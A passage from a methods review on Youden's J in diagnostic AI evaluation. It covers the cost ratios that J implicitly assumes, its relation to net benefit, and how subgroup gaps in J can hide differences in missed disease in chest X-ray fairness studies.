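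This rule does not fix the false positive rate. In group A from the earlier examples, J is highest at a threshold of 0.84, where the FPR is 20% and the TPR is 80%. In group D, whose sick patients' scores are more spread out, J is highest at 1.21, where the FPR is 11% and the TPR is 71%. The maximum J is about 0.60 in both groups. A study that set each group's threshold this way would find nine more missed cases per 100 sick patients in group D than in group A, and nearly all of that difference would come from where the thresholds were set.

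### A chest X-ray model compared with radiologists

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used J to set thresholds for CheXzero, a model trained on MIMIC-CXR images and their reports without disease labels. To classify an image, CheXzero compares it with two sentences, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and scores how much better the first fits.

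They tested the model on 666 X-rays from CheXpert that three radiologists had also read. For each finding, they chose the threshold that maximised J on validation data. They then calculated the share of sick patients missed in each subgroup and compared the gaps between subgroups with the radiologists' average gaps. The model was about as accurate overall as the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.94 for effusion and 0.92 for both lung opacity and a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest). But for all three findings, its gaps by sex, age and race were larger than theirs, and the gap between white men and Black women was especially large.

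This comparison is useful because a hospital deciding whether to adopt a model needs to know how doctors do on the same images. However, attributing the larger gaps to the model's bias would require the model and the radiologists to be at similar operating points, and Yang and colleagues describe no step that matched them. The threshold with the highest J determined the model's balance of misses and false alarms, while each radiologist used their own judgement.

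The balance between sensitivity and specificity affects the size of the gap in misses between subgroups. Suppose group B's scores are all 0.3 lower than group A's. At a threshold of 0.84, a classifier misses 20% of the sick in A and 30% in B. At a threshold of 0, it misses 5% and 8%. The gap shrinks from ten points to less than four because the classifier now flags far more people, including half of the healthy patients in group A. If the radiologists flagged X-rays more freely than the model, they would tend to have smaller gaps for the same reason. A fairer comparison would adjust the model's threshold until its overall false positive rate equalled a given radiologist's, and then compare misses by subgroup. If the radiologists were stricter than the model, this matching could make the model look worse.

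Averaging three radiologists may also have narrowed the human gaps, since a reader who misses more disease in women can offset one who misses more in men, while the model's results were not averaged with another reader's. The reported p-values, one of them about 10⁻²⁰⁶, are far too small for 666 images. They probably come from treating 1,000 random resamples of the same images as independent observations. Black patients account for about 5% of the full CheXpert dataset, so the test set may include only about 35 of their X-rays, and fewer with any given finding.

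For "No finding" on MIMIC-CXR, Yang and colleagues found the same pattern as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, which suggests a score shift. When scores shift, the size of the gap depends on the threshold, so using J to choose the threshold affects the measured gap.

### The costs that J assumes

At a threshold of 0.55, the classifier misses one of the five effusions among the ten patients in the first section and raises one false alarm. At 0.32, it misses none and raises two false alarms. J is 0.6 at both thresholds, so a J-maximising rule counts one miss the same as one false alarm among these patients.

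If the same rates hold for 100 patients, of whom only ten have an effusion, lowering the threshold from 0.55 to 0.32 finds two more effusions and adds 18 false alarms. J is still 0.6 at both thresholds, but one miss now counts the same as nine false alarms.

For the general case, let P be the prevalence. Let C₁ be the cost of missing a sick patient, compared with flagging that patient, and let C₀ be the cost of flagging a healthy patient, compared with not doing so. The average cost of errors per patient is

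C₁ × P × (1 − TPR) + C₀ × (1 − P) × FPR.

Lowering the threshold slightly raises the TPR and the FPR. At the best threshold the saving from the first change equals the expense of the second, so

slope of the ROC curve = (C₀ / C₁) × (1 − P) / P.

Maximising J puts the slope at 1. That is the best threshold only if

C₁ / C₀ = (1 − P) / P.

Smits obtains the same result using a cost ratio, r = C₁ / (C₁ + C₀), which is the share of the total cost that comes from misses. He shows that J assumes r = 1 − P.

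In MIMIC-CXR, an effusion appears in 27% of White patients' scans and about 16% of Black patients' scans. A threshold that maximises J is therefore optimal for White patients only if missing an effusion is about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and for Black patients only if it is about five times as bad. These ratios follow from the prevalence in each group, so someone who uses J to set the threshold has not chosen them. Smits gives the example of lung cancer, which was more common in men, and argues that an oncologist would hardly consider a missed cancer less serious in a man because more men have the disease.

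The rarer the finding, the more weight maximising J gives to a missed case relative to a false alarm. Yang and colleagues also tested their model on 39,053 Spanish X-rays, of which 102 showed multiple nodules. Maximising J is the right rule for that finding only if one missed case is as bad as about 380 false alarms.

For "No finding", a false positive is a sick patient called healthy, and a false negative is a healthy patient who isn't cleared. About 9% of the scans in the CheXpert test set have this label, so maximising J would be optimal only if failing to clear a healthy patient were about ten times as bad as calling a sick one healthy. In MIMIC-CXR, where about a third of studies have the label, it would have to be about twice as bad. Yang and colleagues argue that calling a sick patient healthy is the worse error for a screening tool, but their threshold rule gives that error less weight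 for this label.

J gives equal weight to the two error rates, not to individual errors. Misclassifying one percent of the sick lowers J as much as misclassifying one percent of the healthy, but when few people are sick, one percent of the healthy is many more patients. People still often describe J as giving the two errors equal weight. *Context-Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* (Zerenner, Manohar and colleagues, 2026) describes it this way, while warning that J rarely suits clinical needs.

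Smits compares J with an index that treats false positives and false negatives as equally serious, using an invented test on 120 people with three possible thresholds. The index selects the strictest threshold when 25% of the people are sick and the middle one when 75% are. J selects the middle threshold both times because each threshold's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases.

### J as a special case of net benefit

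Doctors can state how they value the two errors by naming a threshold probability, the chance of disease at which they would be undecided about acting. A threshold probability of 10% means accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive. Net benefit uses this exchange rate to subtract the harm of false positives from the benefit of true positives. For N patients and a threshold probability p,

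net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p).

In terms of rates, this is P × TPR − (1 − P) × FPR × p / (1 − p). If p equals the prevalence P, the factor p / (1 − p) cancels the (1 − P), leaving

net benefit = P × (TPR − FPR) = P × J.

So J equals net benefit divided by prevalence when a doctor's threshold probability equals the prevalence. The first section's table of 1,000 patients, 200 of them with an effusion, shows what happens at other thresholds.

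| Threshold probability | False positives accepted per true positive | Net benefit of the classifier | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.162 | 0.158 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.152 | 0.111 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.130 | 0.000 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.010 | −0.600 |

Dividing 0.130 by the prevalence of 0.20 gives the J of 0.65. J is the same whatever the doctor's threshold probability, but the benefit of using the classifier is not. A doctor with a threshold probability of 50% would gain almost nothing from it compared with flagging nobody, which has a net benefit of 0, and one with a threshold probability of 5% would gain almost nothing compared with flagging everyone.

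In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assess 32 performance measures and rate J "inadvisable". Their main example is ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant to help surgeons decide how extensively to operate. They tested it on 894 women, 49% of whom had cancer. A J-maximising rule would recommend advanced surgery only for women whose chance of cancer is about 50% or higher. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds between 5% and 40%, and a common recommendation is 10%.

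At the 10% threshold, ADNEX had a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.64 and a J of 0.60. But it underestimated the risk of cancer in these women, so Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it to match the observed risks, which put more women above the threshold. By their figures, the recalibrated model found about 13 more cancers and wrongly flagged about 105 more women with benign tumours. That is about eight false positives for each extra cancer, just under the maximum of nine that a 10% threshold implies, so net benefit rose very slightly, from 0.443 to 0.444. J fell from 0.60 to 0.40, so someone who judged the model by J would have rejected the recalibration.

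Van Calster and colleagues call a measure proper if, on average, no model can score better than the one with the correct probabilities. In their simulation of 2,000 datasets, with a prevalence of 30% and a decision threshold of 10%, the correct probabilities gave a J of 0.14. A distorted model, which pushed probabilities below the prevalence towards 0 and the others towards 1, gave a higher J (0.36) but a lower net benefit (0.18 against 0.23). J is proper only when the decision threshold equals the prevalence. The published version of the guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps this conclusion and recommends reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and the distribution of predicted probabilities among patients with and without the disease.

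Van Calster and colleagues also object to minimum sensitivities, because requiring a classifier to find 90% of cancers can require very different decision thresholds in different populations. The same objection applies to a target FPR. If two groups have the same ROC curve and operating point but different prevalences, the slope formula implies a different cost ratio in each, however the point was chosen.

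Conversely, a hospital that valued errors identically in every group would flag everyone above the same predicted probability. As the example of group E showed, the classifier can then find a smaller share of the sick patients in groups where the disease is rarer. Equal error rates and equal valuation of errors are both reasonable aims, but a hospital generally cannot achieve both when prevalence differs between groups. Net benefit makes the valuation explicit but doesn't determine which aim a hospital should prefer.

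The case for net benefit is weaker in research on chest X-ray datasets than it is for ADNEX. Many networks' scores are not calibrated, and a study that compares several networks on old scans may not be meant to inform a particular clinical decision. Under the guidance, researchers can use sensitivity and specificity as descriptive figures if they report them together, which avoids the hidden assumption in J without extra work.

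### The case for J

J's defenders find it convenient because it needs no estimate of costs or prevalence, has a clear zero, and allows simple statistical tests. Silveira and colleagues argue that doctors underuse it, and provide software for comparing the J of two tests. They recommend checking that a test's J is significantly above zero before considering the test. This is a sensible minimum requirement, because a test with a J of 0 is uninformative at any prevalence.

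Their own example shows why J should not also be used to choose the threshold. They cite these figures for PSA as a marker of prostate cancer. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| PSA cut-off (ng/mL) | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.834 | 0.389 | 0.22 |
| 4.1 | 0.205 | 0.938 | 0.14 |
| 10.1 | 0.009 | 0.997 | 0.01 |

Of these three cut-offs, the lowest has the highest J, but it flags 61% of men without cancer. That false positive rate might be acceptable if a positive result led only to a cheap second test, but not if it led straight to a biopsy.

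Smits criticizes J but describes settings where the costs it assumes are roughly right. When a health system screens a population in which few people are sick, a positive result usually leads only to a doctor's visit, so a miss is much worse than a false alarm. When most of the people tested are sick, a positive result may lead directly to an invasive procedure, so false alarms matter more. J likewise gives a false alarm more weight relative to a miss as prevalence rises. Smits objects to using J without checking whether its implied costs fit the setting. He also argues that developers who do not yet know the costs or the prevalence do not need a threshold and can judge a test by its AUC.

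That last argument does not fully apply to subgroup studies, which need a threshold to count misses. A researcher without a cost estimate could reasonably use the J-maximising threshold as one of several, to see whether the gaps between groups persist at stricter and more lenient thresholds.

### Weighted J and thresholds for a purpose

A small change to the formula lets users state the costs themselves. Subtil and Rabilloud (2014), in *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker*, maximise

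sensitivity + R × specificity, where R = (C₀ / C₁) × (1 − P) / P.

R is the slope of the ROC curve at the best threshold, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary J rule. Subtil and Rabilloud applied the weighted version to a blood marker for cancers of the mouth, throat and upper airway. They assumed that these cancers affect 8 in 1,000 people, and clinicians judged that finding a cancer was worth four false alarms. R is then 31, so a point of specificity counts for 31 times as much as a point of sensitivity. The ordinary J weights the two equally, which here amounts to accepting 124 false alarms for each cancer found.

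Their other example used a man's lowest PSA level after ultrasound treatment for prostate cancer to decide whether he needed a biopsy. They judged detecting a recurrence to be 1.5 times as important as avoiding a needless biopsy, and the cancer had returned in 52% of the men. These figures give an R of about 0.6, so the ordinary J rule would have been somewhat too strict.

It is difficult to agree on how serious each type of error is relative to the other. Smits argues that a precise figure is unnecessary, and that judging which error is more important to avoid is enough to improve on a default. Van Calster and colleagues suggest agreeing on a range of thresholds with clinicians, as they did for ADNEX, and plotting net benefit across it. If one model is better throughout the range, no one has to choose a single threshold.

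Some researchers choose different cut-offs for different purposes. Zerenner and colleagues studied a 30-point cognitive test in 1,094 people with Parkinson's disease. They found impairment in at least two areas of cognition at 8.3% of visits. J for detecting this impairment was highest at a cut-off of 24 points or below, where the test had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 83%. At that cut-off, the test would flag about 22% of visits, and false positives would outnumber missed cases by about seven to one.

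For studies that estimate how common impairment is, they propose a cut-off that flags as many people as are actually impaired. This cut-off was 21 or below. It identified only half of the impaired patients, but there were roughly as many false positives as misses. For dementia, which is rarer, the two methods gave cut-offs that were further apart, at 23 and 17 points. Neither cut-off is meant for clinical decisions. For screening, they look for sensitivity and negative predictive value of at least 80%, and for diagnosis, specificity and positive predictive value of at least 80%.

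A rule for choosing a threshold for a particular purpose can also turn out to be equivalent to maximising J. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) criticise J because it ignores how common a disease is in practice. They propose lowering the threshold until one more percentage point of sensitivity would add more than one percentage point to the alert rate, the share of all patients flagged. The alert rate is P × TPR + (1 − P) × FPR, where P is the prevalence. When the alert rate rises exactly as fast as the TPR, so does the FPR, whatever the prevalence. The slope of the ROC curve is then 1, as it is where J is highest, so within a single population their rule and J pick the same threshold. The two thresholds can differ only because Rudolph and colleagues took sensitivity from 563 selected X-rays and alert rates from 15,519 routine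 ones.

In their results, the new threshold raised sensitivity for effusion among outpatients from 47% at the manufacturer's setting to 87%, but also raised the alert rate from 11% to 44%. In the 200 outpatient X-rays that a radiologist checked, this meant 19 more effusions found and 44 more false alarms.

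## What a single J value hides about subgroup gaps

When researchers compare two groups by J, they combine two differences in one number. For groups a and b,

J(a) − J(b) = [TPR(a) − TPR(b)] − [FPR(a) − FPR(b)].

The gap in J between two groups is their gap in sensitivity minus their gap in FPR. If each group has its own threshold, set to give a 20% FPR, the gap in FPR is zero and J is just sensitivity minus 0.20, so it adds no information beyond sensitivity. With a shared threshold, both gaps can be nonzero. They cancel, at least partly, if the same group has the higher sensitivity and the higher FPR, which is the usual pattern when one group's scores are shifted relative to the other's. They add up if one group has the lower sensitivity and the higher FPR.

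In an example from *Fairness Metrics* (2020), one group has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.2, and the other has 0.4 for both. J is 0.5 in the first group and 0 in the second, where the classifier does no better than guessing. The 0.5 gap in J is the sum of a 0.3 difference in sensitivity and a 0.2 difference in FPR.

Equalised odds requires both gaps to be zero, so it implies equal J, but equal J does not imply equalised odds. If one group has a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.20, and another has a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.05, J is 0.65 in both, but the classifier misses 15 of every 100 sick patients in the first group and 30 in the second.

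### Why a score shift barely changes J

At the shared threshold in the earlier example, sensitivity was 80% in group A, 70% in group B, whose scores are all 0.3 lower than A's, and 68% in group C, whose scores separate patients with and without the condition less well. J was 0.60, 0.58 and 0.48, respectively. Sensitivity is about equally low in B and C, but J is 0.02 lower than A's in B and 0.12 lower in C.

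J barely changes in B because it is flat near its maximum, where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. Near that point, a small change in the threshold changes the TPR and the FPR by almost the same amount, so the two changes nearly cancel. Lowering a group's scores slightly has the same effect as raising its threshold, so that barely changes J either.

The normal model shows how flat J is. Let d be the distance between the mean scores of sick and healthy patients, in SDs, and let δ be the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those means. Then

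J(δ) = Φ(d/2 − δ) + Φ(d/2 + δ) − 1 ≈ J(0) − (d/2) × φ(d/2) × δ²,

where φ is the density of the standard normal. Sensitivity falls by about φ(d/2) × δ. In group A, d is 1.68 and the threshold is at the midpoint, so a small downward shift of δ costs about 0.28δ in sensitivity but only 0.24δ² in J. The exact values are:

| Scores lower than A's by | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
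| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 (group B) | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

With a shift of half an SD, the classifier misses 17 more of every 100 sick patients, while J falls by 6 points.

A target FPR of 20% puts typical chest X-ray networks close to this flat stretch. In the normal model, J is highest at an FPR of 23% for an AUC of 0.85, 21% for an AUC of 0.87 and 18% for an AUC of 0.90. These AUCs cover the range that Glocker and colleagues report for their main networks.

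At stricter thresholds, J varies more with the threshold. If the shared threshold is 1.64, which gives group A an FPR of 5%, J is 0.46 in A, 0.37 in B and 0.32 in C. B's J is 0.09 below A's only because its scores are shifted. If B's scores were 0.3 higher than A's instead of lower, its J would be 0.54, and the classifier would look much better for B even though it separates sick from healthy patients equally well in both groups.

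### Subgroup gaps in a foundation-model study

Glocker and colleagues report J for each subgroup in their foundation-model study (posted in 2022, published in 2023), using a shared threshold with an overall FPR of 20%. The foundation model's developers offer it only through a programming interface, so other researchers can obtain its output but cannot retrain it. Glocker and colleagues built three classifiers on that output. CXR-Linear has a single layer, and the other two have three and five hidden layers. They compared these classifiers with a DenseNet-121 trained on the same CheXpert images.

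They tested all four classifiers on a resampled CheXpert test set. The labels were "No finding", pleural effusion, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Some of the results were:

| | White: TPR | FPR | J | Black: TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, DenseNet-121 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Cardiomegaly, CXR-Linear | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
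| Pneumothorax, DenseNet-121 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Effusion, DenseNet-121 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Effusion, CXR-Linear | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

For cardiomegaly, J is almost the same for Black and White patients, but their error rates differ. The DenseNet detects 6 more of every 100 enlarged hearts in Black patients than in White patients, but it also raises 7 more false alarms per 100 patients without an enlarged heart. With CXR-Linear, both gaps are 8 points, so they cancel completely in J.

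The cardiomegaly rates also bear on the earlier question of whether networks learn how common a disease is in each group. In CheXpert, 20% of Black patients' scans and 12% of White patients' scans show cardiomegaly, while effusions are less common in Black patients. The DenseNet flags Black patients more readily for cardiomegaly and less readily for effusion, as it would if it had learned those differences in training. Differences in how the diseases look, or in how radiologists describe them, could produce the same pattern. The J values, which differ between the groups by 1 and 3 points, do not show this pattern.

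For pneumothorax, the DenseNet misses 23 of every 100 collapsed lungs in both groups. J is 5 points higher for Black patients only because they have fewer false alarms. Someone who used J to judge how well the network finds disease would wrongly conclude that it is better at finding collapsed lungs in Black patients. These rates are less certain than the others because the original test set has only 146 scans of Black patients with a pneumothorax.

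### What the headline percentages measure

In their summary, Glocker and colleagues report that performance in detecting effusion "dropped between 10.7% and 11.6% for Black patients" with the three classifiers built on the foundation model. These percentages show how far Black patients' J fell below each classifier's average J over five subgroups (White, Asian, Black, female and male). They don't measure a fall in sensitivity or a difference from White patients. For CXR-Linear, the five values are 0.51, 0.54, 0.44, 0.51 and 0.49, which average 0.498, and 0.44 is 11.6% below that average.

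The five subgroups overlap because every patient belongs to one racial group and one sex. Black patients therefore contribute to the average through three subgroups: their own, women and men. This pulls the average towards their J and makes the gap between the two look smaller. Their J is about 14% lower than that of White patients.

The two groups differ mostly in sensitivity. CXR-Linear finds 62% of effusions in Black patients and 73% in White patients, a gap of 11 points. The FPR is also 4 points lower in Black patients, which reduces the gap in J to 7 points. The classifier misses 38 of every 100 effusions in Black patients, about 40% more than the 27 it misses in White patients.

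The study's other headline figure is a 6.8% to 7.8% drop in performance for women on "No finding". The FPRs, which measure underdiagnosis for this label, barely differ by sex. They are 0.21 for women and 0.19 for men with CXR-Linear, and 0.20 for both with the other two classifiers. Most of the gap in J comes from sensitivity, which for CXR-Linear is 0.76 for women and 0.82 for men. The classifiers built on the foundation model clear fewer healthy women than healthy men, but they miss disease about equally often in both. Women would therefore have more unnecessary follow-up, which is a real disadvantage but less serious than the underdiagnosis a reader might suspect from the word "performance".

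Glocker and colleagues conclude that the foundation model is biased and may be unsafe for clinical use. Its sensitivity gap for effusion is nearly twice the DenseNet's gap of 6 points, which supports their concern more strongly than the percentages do. The cause of the difference is less clear. They acknowledge that part of it may arise because they could train every layer of the DenseNet on CheXpert but could not change the foundation model. They also point out that more than 700,000 of the foundation model's training images came from India.

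### When J favours the group with more missed disease

In the main study by Glocker and colleagues, J for effusion on MIMIC-CXR is about the same in Black and White patients, but the network misses 21 of every 100 effusions in Black patients and 16 in White patients. White patients have a TPR of 0.84, an FPR of 0.22 and a J of 0.63. Black patients have a TPR of 0.79, an FPR of 0.15 and a J of 0.64. J is slightly higher in Black patients even though their sensitivity is lower, but the 95% confidence intervals for J overlap (0.62 to 0.64 for White patients and 0.62 to 0.66 for Black patients), so the two values are best read as equal.

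In the test set, 27% of White patients' scans and 17% of Black patients' scans show an effusion. The rates then correspond to these numbers per 1,000 scans:

| | Scans with an effusion | Missed effusions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 270 | 43 | 161 |
| Black patients | 170 | 36 | 125 |
| Black patients, if they had White patients' rates | 170 | 27 | 183 |

Black patients have fewer missed effusions per 1,000 scans, but only because fewer of them have an effusion. The last row removes this difference in prevalence. Per 1,000 scans, Black patients have about 9 more missed effusions and 58 fewer false alarms than they would at White patients' error rates.

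That exchange avoids six or seven false alarms for each additional miss among Black patients, so whether it benefits them depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At a prevalence of 17%, J weights a miss about five times as heavily as a false alarm, so the exchange raises J slightly. A clinician who considered a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm would judge the exchange harmful.

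In the same study, Glocker and colleagues also trained a network on MIMIC-CXR to predict disease, sex and race together. For effusion, its TPR was 0.86 for White patients and 0.74 for Black patients, and its FPR was 0.23 and 0.11 respectively. Both gaps are 12 points, so J is almost the same for the two groups, at 0.63 and 0.62. Training the network to recognise race as well as disease widened the gap in missed effusions from 5 points to 12, while J hardly changed.

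The overall AUC did not reveal the change either. In the preprint, Glocker and colleagues note that the combined network detected disease about as well as the ordinary one, and take this as a possible sign that race and sex are not informative for the task. The subgroup rates suggest otherwise. If a network with these rates for White patients also adjusted fully for each racial group's effusion prevalence, the normal model would predict a TPR of about 0.76 and an FPR of about 0.14 for Black patients, close to the observed 0.74 and 0.11. Prevalence cannot explain everything, because Asian patients' rates (0.81 and 0.18) were also lower than White patients', although effusion is about equally common in the two groups. When Glocker and colleagues trained their main MIMIC-CXR network three times from different random starts, the results typically varied by less than a point, so chance in training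 probably does not explain a change of this size.

### What equal J does tell a researcher

J's insensitivity makes it a poor measure of missed disease, but it can help explain why two groups differ in sensitivity. If their J values are about the same and the threshold is near J's maximum, the difference is more likely to come from a score shift than from worse separation. Glocker and colleagues use J this way, citing its "largely consistent" values across groups as part of their case that most of the shifts they saw do not reflect worse performance.

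Near the maximum of J, the gap in J between groups is a good estimate of the sensitivity gap that would remain if the groups had the same FPR. The slope of the ROC curve there is about 1, so raising a group's FPR by 5 points also raises its sensitivity by about 5 points. Subtracting the FPR from sensitivity, as J does, therefore makes nearly the same correction as equalizing the FPRs. The table below compares the gap in J with the sensitivity gap that the normal model implies at a common FPR of 20%. Positive numbers mean a higher value for Black patients than for White patients.

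| | Gap in TPR, shared threshold | Gap in J | Estimated gap in TPR at 20% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, DenseNet-121, CheXpert | +0.06 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Pneumothorax, DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Effusion, CXR-Linear, CheXpert | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Effusion, DenseNet-121, MIMIC-CXR | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

In every row, the gap in J is within a point of the estimated gap. For effusion, the gap in J suggests that a little over half of CXR-Linear's 11-point gap in sensitivity comes from poorer separation and the rest from a shift. On MIMIC-CXR, the whole gap seems to come from a shift. For pneumothorax, the DenseNet seems better at separating Black patients with a collapsed lung from those without one, a difference that shows up in J but not in sensitivity alone. At the shared threshold, Black patients benefit from this only through fewer false alarms.

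The agreement holds only when the threshold is near the point where J is highest. At an FPR of 5%, a pure shift can produce a large gap in J. If one group's ROC curve has a different shape, as group D's did, a single value of J also does not describe the rest of the curve. J is most useful to readers of published studies, who usually have only the rates and cannot match the groups' FPRs themselves.

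### Other ways to combine the two gaps

Several other measures summarise departures from equalised odds in one number. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) defines three that use the absolute sizes of the TPR and FPR gaps: the larger gap, the sum of the gaps, and their root mean square. Each is zero only if equalised odds holds, so the gaps cannot cancel out. *FairBalance* (2021) uses the average odds difference, which is the mean of the signed TPR and FPR gaps. Gaps with opposite signs offset each other in this mean, but add up in the difference in J between groups. In the example from *Fairness Metrics*, where the classifier is useless for one group, the average odds difference is only 0.05.

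The gap in J and the signed sum therefore complement each other. Write ΔJ for the gap in J and S for the TPR gap plus the FPR gap. Then

Youden's J is the true positive rate (TPR) minus the false positive rate (FPR), so the difference in J between two subgroups, ΔJ, is the TPR gap minus the FPR gap, with both gaps taken as the first subgroup's rate minus the second's. If S is the sum of the two gaps, the TPR gap is (S + ΔJ) / 2, the FPR gap is (S − ΔJ) / 2, and the larger gap in absolute value is (|S| + |ΔJ|) / 2. Two subgroups with the same J can therefore still differ in both TPR and FPR, each by S / 2.

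S mainly reflects score shifts. Near the maximum of J, ΔJ mainly reflects differences in separation. The larger gap responds to both. The next table applies these measures to the chest X-ray results. Each row gives Black patients' values minus White patients', except the last, which gives women's minus men's. The gaps in J are calculated from rounded rates.

| | Gap in J | Signed sum, S | Larger gap | Gap in AUC |
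|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, CXR-Linear | 0.00 | +0.16 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pneumothorax, DenseNet-121 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | +0.02 |
| Effusion, CXR-Linear | −0.07 | −0.15 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Effusion, combined network, MIMIC-CXR | 0.00 | −0.24 | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| No finding, CXR-Linear, women and men | −0.08 | −0.04 | 0.06 | −0.02 |

The combined network has the biggest disparity when the models are ranked by the larger gap, but it ties for the smallest when they are ranked by J. By AUC, it looks slightly better for Black patients.

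A pure shift of any size leaves AUC unchanged, whereas J misses only moderate shifts. For example, Lotfinia and colleagues found that in their median glaucoma model, the age group with the most false alarms had 42 more per 100 healthy images than the group with the fewest, but none of the age gaps in AUC was statistically significant. *meval* (2025), which describes a toolbox for subgroup analysis, likewise reports that racial groups in MIMIC-CXR had similar ROC curves for "No finding" but different error rates at the same threshold.

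*Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues, 2026) used the larger gap to test whether AI systems that clean up noisy scans make diagnostic networks less fair. On CheXpert, AUC averaged over 12 findings changed by only about 1%, but the larger gap between men and women grew significantly in 8 of 36 combinations of finding and cleaning method. However, the larger gap mixes two kinds of harm. Across the study's classification tasks, the gap between age groups averaged 0.17 before any cleaning, and that number alone does not show whether the networks miss more disease in one age group or raise more false alarms in another.

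An attempt to make a classifier fairer can also succeed on one measure and fail on another. Shoby, Palmer and Kurian (2026), in *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification*, trained networks with a penalty for concentrating evidence of disease in a few features. They set thresholds by maximising J but reported the gaps in TPR and FPR separately. For skin lesions, the TPR gap between patients over 50 and younger patients fell from 10.8 points to 0.9, while the FPR gap stayed at about 12 to 13 points.

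The method nearly eliminated the disparity in sensitivity, left the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps almost unchanged, and greatly widened the gap in J. Shoby and colleagues describe the original network as over-diagnosing older patients, so both gaps ran in the same direction and mostly cancelled in J, leaving a gap of about 2 points. The method made neither the TPR gap nor the FPR gap larger, but it removed most of the TPR gap that had offset the FPR gap, so the gap in J rose to at least 11 points. On glaucoma scans, the TPR gap between the sexes fell from 7.2 to 5.6 points and the FPR gap rose from 2.2 to 4.8, so the sum of the two gaps grew even though the larger one shrank.

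### What to report beside J

The gap between groups doesn't measure how well a classifier works for any of them. A classifier that flags nobody has a J of 0 in every group and satisfies equalised odds. Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026) note in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that a gap in AUC can shrink because the worst-served group does better or because the best-served group does worse, and that only the first benefits patients. They tested ordinary classifiers and simulated quantum ones, and accepted a smaller gap only if overall performance stayed within a margin they had set in advance. Several of the versions with the smallest gaps failed this test because they had become worse overall at telling malignant from benign skin lesions or sick from healthy patients.

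A study that reports J should therefore also give each group's TPR and FPR at the shared threshold, so that readers can see which error differs and in which direction. It should also report the overall FPR at that threshold, which shows whether J is in the flat region where it barely changes when the operating point shifts. Lotfinia and colleagues report the size of the gap and name the groups with the highest and lowest rates, since the gap alone does not identify who is at a disadvantage. If a study gives a percentage change in J, it should state the baseline and the original values.

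Reporting missed cases and false alarms per 1,000 patients, along with each group's prevalence, makes the results easier to apply in a clinic. For effusion on MIMIC-CXR, a hospital could then weigh 9 additional missed effusions against 58 avoided false alarms to decide whether to lower the threshold.

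## Statistical uncertainty in small subgroups

In the previous section, the DenseNet detected 77% of collapsed lungs in both Black and White patients. The CheXpert test set has 146 scans of Black patients with a collapsed lung and 2,826 of White patients. If every scan is an independent observation, the standard error of a sensitivity measured on n₁ sick patients is

√(TPR × (1 − TPR) / n₁),

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. That is about 7 points for Black patients and 1.6 for White patients. The two estimates agree, but the true sensitivities could still differ by 7 points in either direction.

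Of the 2,746 scans of Black patients in the test set, 2,600 show no collapsed lung, so they can't be used to estimate sensitivity. But they do allow a precise estimate of the FPR, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

The formula fails when a group is very small or the rate is close to 0 or 1. If a classifier finds all ten sick patients in a group, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, which *meval* uses for sensitivity and specificity, gives a more believable range of 0.72 to 1.00.

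### Several scans from one patient

The 2,746 scans come from 879 patients, about three each. A network that misses a collapsed lung on one scan may well miss it on the same patient's next scan, so the second scan adds less information than a new patient would. If each patient contributes m scans, and the results for one patient's scans have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

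With three scans per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the variance doubles, and the margin for the 146 scans rises from 7 points to about 10. If the network always gave the same answer for the same patient, the margin would be 12 points. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* covers the same problem in eye research, where it arises when researchers test both of a patient's eyes.

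*Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* (Nashnoush, D'Couto and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. It describes a neural network trained to estimate from a chest X-ray what share of a full breath a patient can blow out in one second. A share below 0.70 indicates obstructed airflow. The test set had 3,273 examinations from 708 patients at a hospital network in Ontario.

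The intervals come from a bootstrap over patients. Each of the 1,000 repetitions draws 708 patients at random with replacement, keeps all of each patient's examinations, and recalculates the sensitivity. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

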